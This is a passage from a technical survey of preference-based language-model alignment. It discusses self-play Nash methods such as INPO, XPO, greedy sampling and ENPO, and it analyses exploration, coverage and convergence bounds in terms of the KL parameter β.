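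Self-play can train a single policy because one player's gain is the other's loss. Changing the objective this way could have made self-play fail, since risk-adjusted payoffs don't generally sum to a constant. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the penalized game is still symmetric enough to have a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. Their proof uses the fact that adding a fixed amount to every outcome shifts a convex risk measure by the same amount.

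The risk measure makes convergence harder. It introduces a distortion, measured by a number $\lambda$ computed from the game, and the extragradient method converges geometrically if $\lambda$ is below β/2. The guaranteed rate then depends on $\beta - 2\lambda$ instead of β. With β = 0.1 and $\lambda$ = 0.04, $\beta - 2\lambda$ is 0.02, so the guaranteed rate is five times slower at the same step size.

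Sampling adds another problem, because risk estimates from a small batch are usually biased, and running longer doesn't remove the bias. Horwitz and colleagues track the bias with a second, faster-moving estimate and subtract it. In a simulated Bradley-Terry game with 15 samples per estimate, this lowered the final squared error from about $10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

The main version of the method applies the risk measure only to the opponent's responses. A response that splits raters evenly and one that leaves every rater indifferent both have a win rate of 0.5, so this version treats them alike. Protecting a minority of raters requires data that record who gave each verdict and another risk measure over groups of raters, which the framework allows.

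### Settings in actual language-model runs

Published runs differ greatly from the theory. Zhang and colleagues trained INPO for three rounds, each on about 20,000 new prompts. Each round contains many gradient steps, which together approximate a single mirror descent update.

The step sizes are even further from the theory. When Liu and colleagues tuned INPO, it did best with a step size of 500 in the notation used here and with ηβ fixed at 1/3, which puts β at about 0.0007. At that β, their convergence theorem would limit the step size to about 0.0013. If two responses' win rates differ by one percentage point, an exact update of size 500 would change the odds between them by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 150. A short round of training probably stops well before the exact solution, so limited optimization has to account for much of the stability of these runs, and none of the theorems describe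 it.

Liu and colleagues also trained for longer than usual, running 18 rounds of 10,000 prompts each. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, INPO and iterative IPO improved for six rounds, but then their average win rate against all the compared models fell quickly. A policy circling an equilibrium should gain against some opponents as it loses to others, so this decline looks more like the model breaking down. Cutting the step size to 10 made training stable but lowered the best result.

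COMAL kept improving on the same Llama model. It moved the reference policy every six rounds, but it also cut its step size from 500 to 10 after the sixth round. The methods it beat used one step size throughout, so the Llama comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. The run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model avoids this problem because all the methods kept a step size of 500. Training was stable for all of them, and COMAL beat INPO 57.9% of the time and iterative IPO 56.9% of the time, as judged by the same oracle used in training.

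## Why can sampling from the current policy miss the best responses?

Self-play produces almost no evidence about a good answer that the current policy rarely gives. How much this matters depends on how rare the good answer is under the reference policy and how far the KL penalty lets training move towards it.

### A game in which self-play learns nothing

Nan and colleagues constructed a small game in which INPO, the self-play method that fits each update to single verdicts, gets stuck. The game has one prompt and three responses. Response a always beats b, b always beats c, and a and c tie. No response beats a more than half the time, so without a penalty, always answering a is a Nash policy. The reference policy gives a and c a probability of $e^{-1/(4\beta)}$ each and gives b the remaining probability.

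With β = 0.02, that probability is about 3.7 in a million. INPO starts at the reference policy, so nearly every pair it collects is b against b. If it draws 100 pairs per round, each round has about a 0.15% chance of containing a or c, and there is about a 90% chance that neither appears in 67 rounds. On average, the first a or c appears after about 134,000 responses, or 670 rounds.

More generally, with $n$ pairs per round, if $4n(T+1) \le \delta e^{1/(4\beta)}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the duality gap stays above a positive constant through round $T$, and regret grows in proportion to $T$. The number of rounds this covers is very sensitive to β because of the exponential. With β = 0.01 and the same 100 pairs, the bound holds for about 18 million rounds instead of 67. With β = 0.05, a and c are common enough that at least one will probably appear in the first round.

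A learner stuck at the reference policy is easy to beat. At β = 0.02, an opponent that always answers *a* wins nearly every comparison against it and incurs a KL penalty of 0.02 × 12.5 = 0.25, which leaves a payoff of 0.75 and a duality gap of 0.5. The equilibrium policy answers *a* about 79% of the time, *c* 18% and *b* only 3%. Nan and colleagues' proof uses a looser lower bound on the gap, $2\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$. This bound is 0.14 here and shrinks as β falls, whereas the gap against unrestricted opponents stays near 0.5.

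If the learner knew the win rates, the same update would work well. With a step size of 1, exact mirror descent multiplies the odds of a over b by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ in the first update, and a overtakes b after about 35 updates. INPO's policy class in the example contains both these exact updates and the equilibrium, so the failure is not caused by a limit on what the model can represent.

### A loss that cannot tell policies apart

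INPO's loss measures the squared difference between η/2 and a log-ratio comparing the two responses. When both responses are b, the log-ratio is zero for every policy, so the loss is always $\eta^2/4$. Every available policy therefore minimizes the loss, and the proof breaks the tie by having INPO keep the reference policy.

A different rule might pick another policy at random and happen to find a. The theorem therefore shows that INPO can fail in this way, not that every implementation must. But the rule it assumes is a fair model of gradient training, because a constant loss has a zero gradient and leaves the weights unchanged.

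Real text is less extreme than the three-response game. Two sampled responses are rarely identical, and comparisons between them do change the weights. All responses share those weights, so an update from one pair also affects unsampled responses. Suppose b stands for short answers and a for a long, worked solution. If raters prefer the slightly longer of two short answers, training may approach a in small steps. But if the longer answers win by padding, training may lead to more padding instead of a worked solution. The three-response game has no intermediate answers, so it can't be used to study either possibility.

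A worst case also doesn't establish how often such games occur. Nan and colleagues chose the reference probabilities to fit β, so that response a is rare enough to be missed but common enough for the equilibrium to favor it. Lowering β in a real run doesn't make good responses any rarer. Published runs use values of β around 0.0025 or below, at which $e^{1/(4\beta)}$ exceeds $10^{43}$, and INPO still improves the models it trains. Those improvements must come from responses the model could already produce, and we can't tell from its scores whether it missed better ones.

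### XPO: an optimistic version of DPO

The same failure occurs when preferences do follow hidden scores. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) analyze online DPO, which fits the DPO loss to all the comparisons so far, draws two new responses from the fitted policy, and repeats. They prove that for any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with only two responses where, with constant probability, every policy from the first $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best penalized reward. At β = 0.02, that is about 259 rounds. Their proof extends to DPO on a fixed dataset and to the version of online DPO that collects large batches.

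Researchers often attribute the weaknesses of DPO on a fixed dataset to a lack of on-policy sampling. Xie and colleagues stress that missing the best responses is a different failure, because online DPO already samples on-policy. New samples correct the model's estimates of how good its responses are, but do little to correct its estimates for responses it never generates.

Their remedy, XPO, makes two changes. Each round pairs a response from the current policy with a response $\tilde y$ from the reference policy, and the next policy minimizes the DPO loss plus one extra term:

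$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \left\{ \alpha \sum_{i \le t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i) \;-\; \sum_{i \le t} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-)}\right) \right\}.$$

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the likelihood of its examples. The extra term has the opposite sign, so it favors policies that give low probability to the reference policy's responses. These policies shift that probability to responses that the comparisons provide less information about. When every sampled response is b, the DPO part is the same for all policies, so the extra term favors the policy least likely to produce b.

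The exact solution behind DPO gives a more precise interpretation of the extra term. In that solution, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ equals $r(y) - V$, where $V$, which cancels in DPO's loss, is the highest penalized reward that any policy can achieve. For a reference response $\tilde y$ with a given reward, a lower $\pi(\tilde y)$ therefore implies a higher $V$. Among policies that explain the comparisons equally well, the extra term favors the one that implies the highest achievable reward. Theorists call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. The policy is good if the implied reward is real, and otherwise comparisons of its own responses show that the implied reward is wrong.

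Suppose response $y_1$ is common and $y_2$ is rare, with probability 3.7 in a million, again at β = 0.02. One candidate policy treats them as equally good, which makes it identical to the reference policy. Another implies that $y_2$ scores one point higher, so at this β it almost always answers $y_2$. As long as the data contain only $y_1$, the extra term selects the second candidate, and the next round compares $y_2$ with $y_1$.

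Suppose the two responses are equally good. Raters then split evenly, but the optimistic policy predicts that 73% will prefer $y_2$. This error raises its DPO loss by about 0.12 per comparison, and the extra term offsets that increase by about 37.5α. The comparisons can correct the error only if α is below about 0.003, so α must be set carefully. In Xie and colleagues' theorem, α is proportional to $\beta/\sqrt{T}$.

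The theorem says that XPO gets within ε of the best penalized reward after a number of comparisons of order $C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi| / \varepsilon^2$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and the bound leaves out logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores. The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is defined as

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\, \max_{\pi,\,y}\, \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

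The coverability coefficient measures how well the best single sampling distribution μ could cover every policy under consideration. With two responses it is at most 2, since μ can split its probability evenly. Earlier guarantees use the reference policy instead of μ, which can give a coefficient of about 268,000 in the example above. XPO avoids the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ because its guarantee depends on coverability instead.

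The guarantee is harder to use for language models. In the worst case, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is as large as the number of possible responses, and it is small only if the candidate policies resemble one another. The extra term also makes the optimization non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the optimization to get harder as β shrinks, which is where exploration matters most. The theorem applies to the best policy from the whole run, selected with validation data, not to the final one. In a preliminary experiment, they found that XPO matched non-exploring DPO variants with significantly less preference data.

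### Other methods for scalar rewards

Two other groups posted DPO variants with similar bonuses shortly before XPO appeared. Cen and colleagues proposed VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization), and a group led by Shenao Zhang proposed SELM (self-exploring language models). Both groups reported gains from exploration. According to Xie and colleagues, VPO's guarantee covers only linear problems and depends exponentially on the KL parameter, and SELM has no guarantee on the number of comparisons. Xie and colleagues were describing competing methods in 2024, and later versions may differ.

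PbPO, the method in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026), separates exploring from improving. It describes each response by a vector of $d$ features. Before collecting new feedback, it trains an "enhancer" policy whose responses differ from the previous policy's in directions that past comparisons have covered poorly. A rater then compares one response from each policy.

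PbPO trains its main policy much more cautiously. It keeps a set of reward models that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one, and trains the policy to improve on the previous policy under the least favorable model in the set. The players in what Jia calls a game are a policy and a reward model, and the method still assumes that preferences follow a hidden score.

Jia proves that after $K$ comparisons the regret is at most of order $\kappa d \sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better than order $d\sqrt{K}$. Here κ measures how little information a comparison gives when one response is far better than the other. It is about 5 if scores differ by at most one point and about 150 if they can differ by five. The objective has no KL penalty, so β doesn't appear in the bound.

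### Why the argument for XPO fails in a game

Nan and colleagues give three reasons why XPO's analysis doesn't carry over to preference games. The most basic is that a general preference model may not assign each response a score $r(y)$. Without such scores, the identity that links a policy's probabilities to the highest achievable reward no longer holds, and lowering the probability of reference responses can no longer be interpreted as optimism.

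A game also has no fixed objective to be optimistic about, because the quality of a response depends on the opponent, and in self-play the opponent changes with every update. Optimism about the value of the game doesn't help either, because by symmetry that value is always one half, whatever people prefer.

Finally, besides finding good responses, the learner must know how its responses fare against any that an opponent might choose, including ones neither player has produced so far, because the duality gap measures a policy against its worst-case opponent. Even plenty of data on the current policy may reveal very little about that opponent.

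In the three-response game, suppose the learner samples as XPO does and compares every new response with one from the reference policy, which is nearly always b. It learns that a beats b and that b beats c. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies that a beats c by an even larger margin. In a general game, a and c may tie, as they do here, or c may always beat a, and the comparisons with b would be the same in both cases. If c always beats a, the policy that always answers a has a duality gap of 1, since an opponent that always answers c wins every time with the same KL penalty.

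With $k$ responses, a Bradley-Terry learner needs only $k-1$ score differences, and one fixed comparator can supply them all. A general game has $k(k-1)/2$ separate win rates, which also makes old data less useful. Nan and colleagues point out that one new pair per round is enough for XPO only when its comparator stays fixed, and a fixed comparator rules out efficient learning in a game.

Exploration is still possible in games. Ye and colleagues proposed an optimistic algorithm in 2024 whose regret for general preferences is of order $\sqrt{T}$, without an exponential factor. It draws its second response from an enhancer policy chosen to be as uncertain as possible relative to the main policy. The algorithm is computationally difficult because it fits an explicit preference model and needs a routine that solves the resulting game in every round.

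### Greedy sampling

All of this suggests that a learner has to explore deliberately. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind SPPO, seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and gets a verdict. It fits a preference model to all the verdicts so far by maximum likelihood, then adopts the Nash policy of the fitted model. They call it greedy because it adds no bonus for uncertainty. This sense of the word is unrelated to the greedy mirror descent step in the previous section.

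Wu and colleagues prove that its regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$e^{1/\beta}\; d_{\mathcal P}\, \log(N_{\mathcal P}\, T/\delta),$$

where $N_{\mathcal P}$ is the number of candidate preference models, one of which must be correct, $d_{\mathcal P}$ measures how many surprises that collection can hold, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. (They write η for 1/β.) This is the stricter kind of regret, in which the opponent may change in every round.

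The KL penalty is why the growth is $\log T$, which is much slower than the usual $\sqrt{T}$. Because the penalized objective curves around its optimum, a small error in the estimated win rates causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. After $t$ comparisons the error is roughly $1/\sqrt{t}$, so its square is roughly $1/t$. Over 10,000 rounds, the errors add up to about 199 and their squares to about 10.

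The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ comes from not exploring. Under the penalty, any policy that could be an equilibrium gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. Sampling from the reference policy therefore yields some evidence about every response such a policy could give. But the proof has to convert errors under other policies into errors under the reference policy, and each unit of evidence may count for as little as $e^{-1/\beta}$.

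This tradeoff is favorable when β is large. At β = 1 the factor is 2.7, and if all other constants were equal, the greedy bound would fall below $\sqrt{T}$ after about 200 rounds. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and under the same assumption this would take roughly 340 billion rounds. The corresponding result for a fixed dataset depends even more strongly on β, with a term of $e^{8/\beta}$ in the number of comparisons it requires.

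Wu and colleagues ran simulations with six possible responses and linear preference models, and found that greedy and optimistic sampling accumulated regret at similar rates, with greedy slightly worse by the end. The simulations used β = 1, where no response can be more than 2.7 times as likely at equilibrium as under the reference policy, so they could hardly have revealed a coverage problem. For general preferences, the full optimistic method was also too hard to compute, so the simulations used a simplified version that picked the second response by a small tournament among samples from the current policy.

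Lee and colleagues show that the squared error also appears with penalties other than KL. They study generalized bilinear preferences, in which each response has a feature vector and a skew-symmetric matrix turns two such vectors into the advantage of one response over the other. These preferences can form cycles, as when three vectors at the corners of a triangle reproduce rock-paper-scissors. They prove that the squared estimation error bounds the duality gap of any greedy policy, using only the strong convexity of the penalty and the skew symmetry of the matrix. According to Nan and colleagues, though, the logarithmic regret bound still contains a factor exponential in 1/β when the penalty is KL.

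Nan and colleagues report that a 2025 method by Nayak and colleagues for penalized two-player games achieves logarithmic regret without the exponential factor, provided that the unknown quantities are linear in known features. The method avoids the factor by sampling optimistic best responses instead of sampling greedily.

| Method | Preferences | Guarantee or failure | Exponential in 1/β? |
|---|---|---|---|
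| Online DPO | Bradley-Terry | can stay far from the optimum | yes |
| INPO | general | can have regret proportional to $T$ | yes |
| XPO | Bradley-Terry | error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ | no |
| PbPO | Bradley-Terry, linear scores | regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ | no KL penalty |
| Ye and colleagues' optimistic method | general | regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ | no |
| Greedy sampling | general | regret of order $\log T$ | yes |
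| Lee and colleagues | generalized bilinear | regret of order $\log T$ | yes, with KL |
| Nayak and colleagues | linear | regret of order $\log T$ | no |

### How β and coverage decide the matter

The greedy results are consistent with the INPO counterexample. In the counterexample at β = 0.02, the greedy algorithm also starts from the reference policy and samples almost nothing but b. If it kept answering b until a or c first appeared, after about 67,000 rounds on average, its regret by then would be about 17,000. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ alone is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the theorem allows this failure and far worse ones.

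Consider a response that always beats what the reference policy usually says but has a reference probability of only $p$. A learner that never finds it stays at the reference policy, whose duality gap is approximately

$$2\beta \log\left(1 + p\, e^{1/(2\beta)}\right).$$

The table keeps $p$ at 3.7 in a million and changes only β.

| β | Duality gap if the learner never finds the response | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ in the greedy bound |
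|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.008 | $4.9 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 0.03 | 0.25 | $3.0 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |

At β = 0.1, a learner that misses the response loses almost nothing. Even a learner that knew every win rate would give it a probability of only about 0.06%, because the penalty for moving further outweighs the gain. A strong penalty therefore makes exploration unnecessary, since rare responses no longer matter. At β = 0.02, missing the response leads to a loss of half a unit, and the greedy bound stops being informative well before β falls this low.

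Deliberate exploration is also unnecessary when the reference policy has good coverage of the best responses. If it gave the winning response a probability of 1%, a round of 100 pairs would include that response 87% of the time, and two rounds would include it 98% of the time, whatever the value of β. Deliberate exploration matters when β is small and the reference policy rarely produces the best responses.

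Published runs easily meet the condition on β. At β = 0.0025, the factor in the greedy bound is $e^{400}$. Runs that stop long before equilibrium don't move as far from the reference policy as such a small penalty allows, but the penalty is clearly too weak to make rare responses irrelevant. The remaining question is coverage, which can't be calculated from a formula, because a language model gives any exact string a tiny probability and what matters is how often it produces the right kind of answer.

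The number of samples roughly indicates what a run can find. Nan and colleagues' INPO runs sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts per round. With eight samples, the model will usually miss any kind of answer that it gives to a prompt less than about one time in twelve. Across all the prompts, a kind of answer with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about 16 times per round, and one with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear. Whether 16 appearances are enough depends on how well the model generalizes from one prompt to another, which none of these theorems address.

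## How can training choose opponents that expose what it has not learned?

A policy's duality gap depends on the opponent that does best against it, whose responses may never have appeared in training. The methods below therefore add an explorer, a second source of responses meant to provide comparisons where the learner has learned least about the game.

An opponent should try responses that might still beat the learner, not just novel ones. A string of random characters is very novel, but an opponent that answers with one will lose. Nan and colleagues cite work by Loftin and colleagues showing that naive optimism can waste samples on parts of a game with no strategic importance.

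### What a fixed dataset has to contain

General preferences differ most clearly from single-reward models when the learner has a fixed dataset and can't request more comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single reward, a cautious learner can do well if the data cover the best policy. Nan and colleagues credit Cui and Du (2022) and Huang and colleagues (2025) with establishing this difference for fixed datasets.

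A small example shows how a separation can arise. Suppose the dataset compares only responses a and b and shows that they tie. A third response, c, never appears. At least three games fit these data equally well:

| Game | c against a | c against b | A Nash policy (no penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c exposes b | tie | c always wins | always a |
| c exposes a | c always wins | tie | always b |
| c is useless | c always loses | c always loses | any mixture of a and b |

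In each game, the dataset fully covers a Nash policy. But for any policy the learner chooses, some opponent in at least one game beats it at least two thirds of the time. The opponent can answer c in the two games where c exposes something, and a in the game where c is useless. Averaged over the three games, each response loses to this opponent two thirds of the time, so any mixture of responses does too.

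Under the Bradley-Terry model, a tie between a and b means they have equal scores, so c must do equally well against both. This rules out the games in which c exposes a or b. If the data cover the best policy, the learner can safely answer a.

In the general game, the data must show how the Nash policy fares against every opponent. Ye and colleagues make this precise with a pessimistic algorithm for fixed datasets. It keeps every preference function that fits the data almost as well as the best one. It then rates each policy by its payoff under the least favorable of these functions, against the strongest opponent. With $n$ comparisons and $|\mathcal P|$ candidate functions, the policy with the best rating falls short of the equilibrium value by at most

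$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C \log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. The coverage coefficient $C$ compares two squared errors of the fitted preference function: its error on the Nash policy against an opponent, and its average error on the dataset. It takes the largest such ratio over all opponents and all candidates for the true function. In the example above, $C$ is infinite.

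Ye and colleagues doubt that $C$ is ever small for language models. They cite a training run by Bai and colleagues in which the trained policy's responses were on average more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as likely as under the initial policy. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, one of which they had used to collect data for aligning the other. These figures show that the policies rarely produce the same strings, but they don't measure $C$, which depends on how well a preference function generalizes from one string to another. The case against fixed datasets is therefore plausible but not proven.

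Wu and colleagues' greedy method for fixed datasets needs coverage of only one policy, even when preferences are general. This seems to contradict the separation, but the KL penalty explains the difference, as it does in their online result. The penalty keeps every possible equilibrium or best reply close enough to the reference policy that data covering one of them cover them all, up to a factor that grows exponentially as β shrinks.

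### An opponent chosen for uncertainty

A learner that can ask for new verdicts can fill the gaps itself. In Ye and colleagues' online method, a main policy plays the Nash policy of the fitted preference model $\hat P_t$, and an enhancer provides the other response in each comparison. The enhancer is the policy $\pi_2$ that maximizes

$$\Gamma_t(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \max_{P}\; \frac{\big|P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \hat P_t(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2)\big|}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_{s<t} D_s(P)}}.$$

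Here $\pi_1$ is the main policy, $P$ ranges over the candidate preference functions, and $D_s(P)$ is the mean squared difference between $P$ and $\hat P_t$ on the pairs from round $s$. The small constant λ prevents division by zero. The ratio is large when some candidate is close to the fitted model on past data but differs from it on the proposed match.

Suppose the main policy always answers a, the only earlier round compared a with b, and λ is 0.01. A candidate that changes the win rate of a against c by 0.5, and changes nothing else, has a ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5. A candidate that instead changes the win rate of a against b by 0.5 contradicts the earlier round, so its ratio is only $0.5/\sqrt{0.26} \approx 0.98$. The enhancer therefore answers c.

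The main policy needs no bonus for uncertainty, because the enhancer does all the exploring. Ye and colleagues prove that some round produces a policy within ε of the equilibrium value once the number of rounds $T$ is at least twice the eluder coefficient. This coefficient limits how often a learner that has fitted the earlier pairs can still predict a new one badly. Each round needs $18\,T \log(2T|\mathcal P|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. With an eluder coefficient of 10, a million candidate functions ($|\mathcal P|$), ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure (δ), this means 20 rounds of about 740,000 comparisons, or nearly 15 million in all. The theorem doesn't identify the good round, so the algorithm picks a policy using validation data.

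Maximizing uncertainty alone could lead the enhancer to strange responses, so Ye and colleagues also describe a version that limits the enhancer's KL divergence from the main policy, with a looser limit where uncertainty is greater. The policies within this limit always include the main policy's best opponent, and the restricted enhancer also converges to the Nash policy.

### What the tournament leaves out

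Nobody can compute $\Gamma_t$ exactly for a large neural network, so in their experiments Ye and colleagues sampled four responses from the main policy, ran a small tournament among them, and used the winner as the enhancer's response. When responses have a consistent ranking, picking the best of $n$ samples gives a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from the original policy, or about 0.64 for four samples. The enhancer therefore stays close to the main policy, as it should according to the theory.

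But the tournament selects the winning response even if earlier data already show that it wins, because it doesn't measure uncertainty. It also can't make any response more than four times as likely as it is under the main policy, so a response with probability 3.7 in a million under the main policy has probability at most about 15 in a million under the enhancer.

Ye and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and trained it for three rounds, refitting the preference model each round to all the data collected so far. The resulting model beat one trained with IPO on a fixed dataset in 78% of comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, it won 17.7% of the time, while the IPO model won 9.4% and the starting model 4.6%.

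These gains may come mostly from collecting new data. Ye and colleagues compared their method only with offline training, not with an online method whose second response came straight from the main policy. The 78% was also measured using the same preference model that supplied the training verdicts, although GPT-4 ranked the methods in the same order.

### BENPO: exploring one response at a time

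Nan and colleagues propose three algorithms with explorers, which differ in how much idealized computation they need. BENPO is closest to Ye and colleagues' method. Each round, it fits a preference model $\hat P_t$, computes the model's Nash policy $\pi_t$, and draws one response $y_t$ from it. It then searches all possible responses for the one whose result against $y_t$ is most uncertain, and queries the oracle once to compare the two. Ye and colleagues choose a whole policy as the explorer, whereas BENPO chooses a single response after drawing $y_t$.

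The choice follows from a bound on the duality gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t) \le \frac{4}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\Big[\max_{y'} \big(P(y \succ y') - \hat P_t(y \succ y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The model needs to be accurate only for responses the learner gives, but its accuracy must hold against every possible reply. BENPO queries the reply for which the model's error could be largest, and a candidate class with a finite eluder coefficient can't produce large errors indefinitely. As in the greedy analysis, the KL penalty makes the gap depend on the squared error, so the total gap grows only logarithmically.

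BENPO can escape the three-response game in which INPO gets stuck. In that game, a always beats b, b always beats c, a and c tie, and the reference policy almost always answers b. Every preference function gives b a win rate of one half against itself, so that comparison has no uncertainty. If $y_t$ is b and the candidate functions disagree about the other responses, BENPO must test a or c in the first round.

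From the proof, the duality gaps over $T$ rounds add up to at most

$$\frac{8\,d_{\mathcal P}}{\beta}\Big(4 \log\frac{2T|\mathcal P|}{\delta} + \lambda\Big) + \frac{16 \log(2/\delta)}{\beta},$$

where $d_{\mathcal P}$ is the eluder coefficient. With β = 0.02, $d_{\mathcal P}$ = 10, a million candidate functions and a 5% chance of failure, the average gap is at most about 0.5 after a million rounds and 0.05 after ten million. These are large numbers, but the greedy bound contains a factor of $5 \times 10^{21}$ at the same β.

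BENPO is computationally demanding. It needs an oracle that solves a complete preference game in every round. It also has to search every possible response for the one on which plausible preference functions differ most. Nan and colleagues note that all known methods with logarithmic regret rely on a game-solving oracle.

### ENPO, step by step

ENPO, short for Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization, avoids both the preference model and the game solver. Like INPO, it fits a policy directly to the mirror descent update. Its learner and explorer both start at the reference policy, and round $t$ has four steps:

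1. Draw $t$ pairs of responses, one response in each from the learner's policy two rounds back, $\pi_{t-2}$, and the other from the latest explorer, $\hat\pi_{t-1}$. Add them to the pairs from earlier rounds.
2. Compare every response in this collection with $t$ new draws from the learner's latest policy, $\pi_{t-1}$, to estimate its win rate against that policy.
3. Fit the new policy $\pi_t$ to these win rates.
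4. Choose a new explorer $\hat\pi_t$.

The fitting step minimizes

$$-\alpha_t \sum_{\tilde y} \log \pi(\tilde y) \;+\; \sum_{s \le t} \operatorname*{mean}_{(y,y') \text{ from round } s} \Big(h_{t-1}(\pi, y, y') - \eta\big[\hat P(y \succ \pi_{t-1}) - \hat P(y' \succ \pi_{t-1})\big]\Big)^2.$$

The log-ratio $h_{t-1}$ is the one in INPO's loss, taken relative to $\pi_{t-1}$. If the win rates are exact, the mirror descent update makes every squared term zero whichever pairs the data contain, so an explorer can choose the responses. The single-verdict trick that Zhang and colleagues use in INPO requires both responses to come from the current policy. ENPO avoids this restriction by measuring each response separately against that policy. But the current policy changes every round, so old pairs need new verdicts, and the number of verdicts in a round grows roughly as $t^3$.

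The term with weight $\alpha_t$ keeps the new policy close to the previous one. The responses $\tilde y$ are draws from $\pi_{t-1}$, so the average of $-\log \pi(\tilde y)$ approximates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t-1} \,\|\, \pi)$ plus a constant. The term therefore penalizes a policy that stops giving responses the previous policy often gave. It has the opposite sign from XPO's exploration bonus and only stabilizes training, while exploration comes from the explorer.

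### Disagreement between policies

To choose the explorer, ENPO looks for a rival policy π that fits the old data about as well as the learner but disagrees with it elsewhere. Write $g(y) = \log\big(\pi_t(y)/\pi(y)\big)$ for their disagreement on a response. The explorer is the policy $\tilde\pi$ that, together with the best choice of rival, maximizes

$$\frac{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \pi_{t-1}}[g(\tilde y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \tilde\pi}[g(y')]\Big)^2}{\lambda + \sum_{s \le t} \operatorname*{mean}_{(y,y') \text{ from round } s} \big(g(y) - g(y')\big)^2}.$$

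The numerator measures how much the disagreement changes between the learner's responses and the explorer's, and the denominator measures how much it changes across pairs already compared in training. In the fitting step, log-ratios between responses represent differences in win rate. Two policies with different log-ratios therefore make different predictions about which responses win, so ENPO can look for uncertainty without a preference model.

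In the three-response game at β = 0.02, ENPO's first round collects only b, and the learner stays at the reference policy. Pairs of b with b add nothing to the denominator for any rival. If the rival is the Nash policy, $g$ is about 3.5 for b and −12.3 for a. An explorer that copied the reference policy would have a numerator close to zero. The Nash policy answers a or c about 97% of the time, so an explorer that plays it gets a difference of about 15 before squaring. The maximization therefore picks an explorer that mostly answers a or c, so one of them probably appears in the second round, far sooner than with INPO.

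This success depends on searching the whole list of candidate policies, some of which give the answer a. For a language model, training would have to find such an explorer by gradient steps on sampled text. If the samples come from the reference policy, they do not contain a, and the search has the same problem as INPO.

### What the regret bound requires

Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO's regret grows at most as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, with no factor exponential in 1/β. The main part of the bound is

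$$\frac{1 + 2e^{\eta(2V+1)}}{\eta}\left(\frac{V}{\beta} + 20\sqrt{S \lambda T}\right), \qquad \eta = \frac{2\beta}{1+4\beta^2},$$

where λ is of order $(\log T)^2/\beta^2$. The coefficient $S$ is at least 1 and limits how often the explorer can find large new disagreements. The constant $V$ comes from an assumption that any two candidate policies differ by at most $V/\beta$ in the log-probability of any response.

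The theorem also assumes a finite list of candidate policies that includes the Nash policy and, for each policy on the list, its exact mirror descent update. A finite list can't contain an endless sequence of updates, so Nan and colleagues drop the update requirement close to the equilibrium. The guarantee then covers the best policy of the run. Picking that policy requires comparing duality gaps, which nobody can compute for a language model.

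In the INPO counterexample, a learner stuck at the reference policy has a regret of about 0.25 per round. With $V$ = 5/4 as in that example, $S$ = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, ENPO's bound falls below this regret only after roughly $6 \times 10^{16}$ rounds at β = 0.02, while INPO finds a or c after about 134,000 responses on average. At β = 0.0025, ENPO's bound needs about $3 \times 10^{20}$ rounds, but INPO needs about $10^{43}$ responses. The provable advantage therefore appears only when β is small. The calculation for the three-response game suggests that ENPO's upper bound is far too pessimistic about what it would do in practice.

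ENPO is also idealized. It replaces the game solver with a search over pairs of policies, and nobody has shown how to do that search when the policies are neural networks.

### How DENPO simplifies the explorer

The experiments use a simpler algorithm, Direct ENPO (DENPO). Nan and colleagues derive its explorer in four steps, each removing part of the original problem.

They begin with the identity $A^2/B = \max_\omega (2A\omega - B\omega^2)$ for positive $B$. It turns ENPO's ratio into a reward for disagreeing on the explorer's responses minus a penalty for disagreeing on responses already in the data. They then replace the terms for observed data with a single KL penalty of weight $k$:

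$$\max_{\tilde\pi}\, \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tilde\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi(y)}\right] - k\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t-1} \,\|\, \pi).$$

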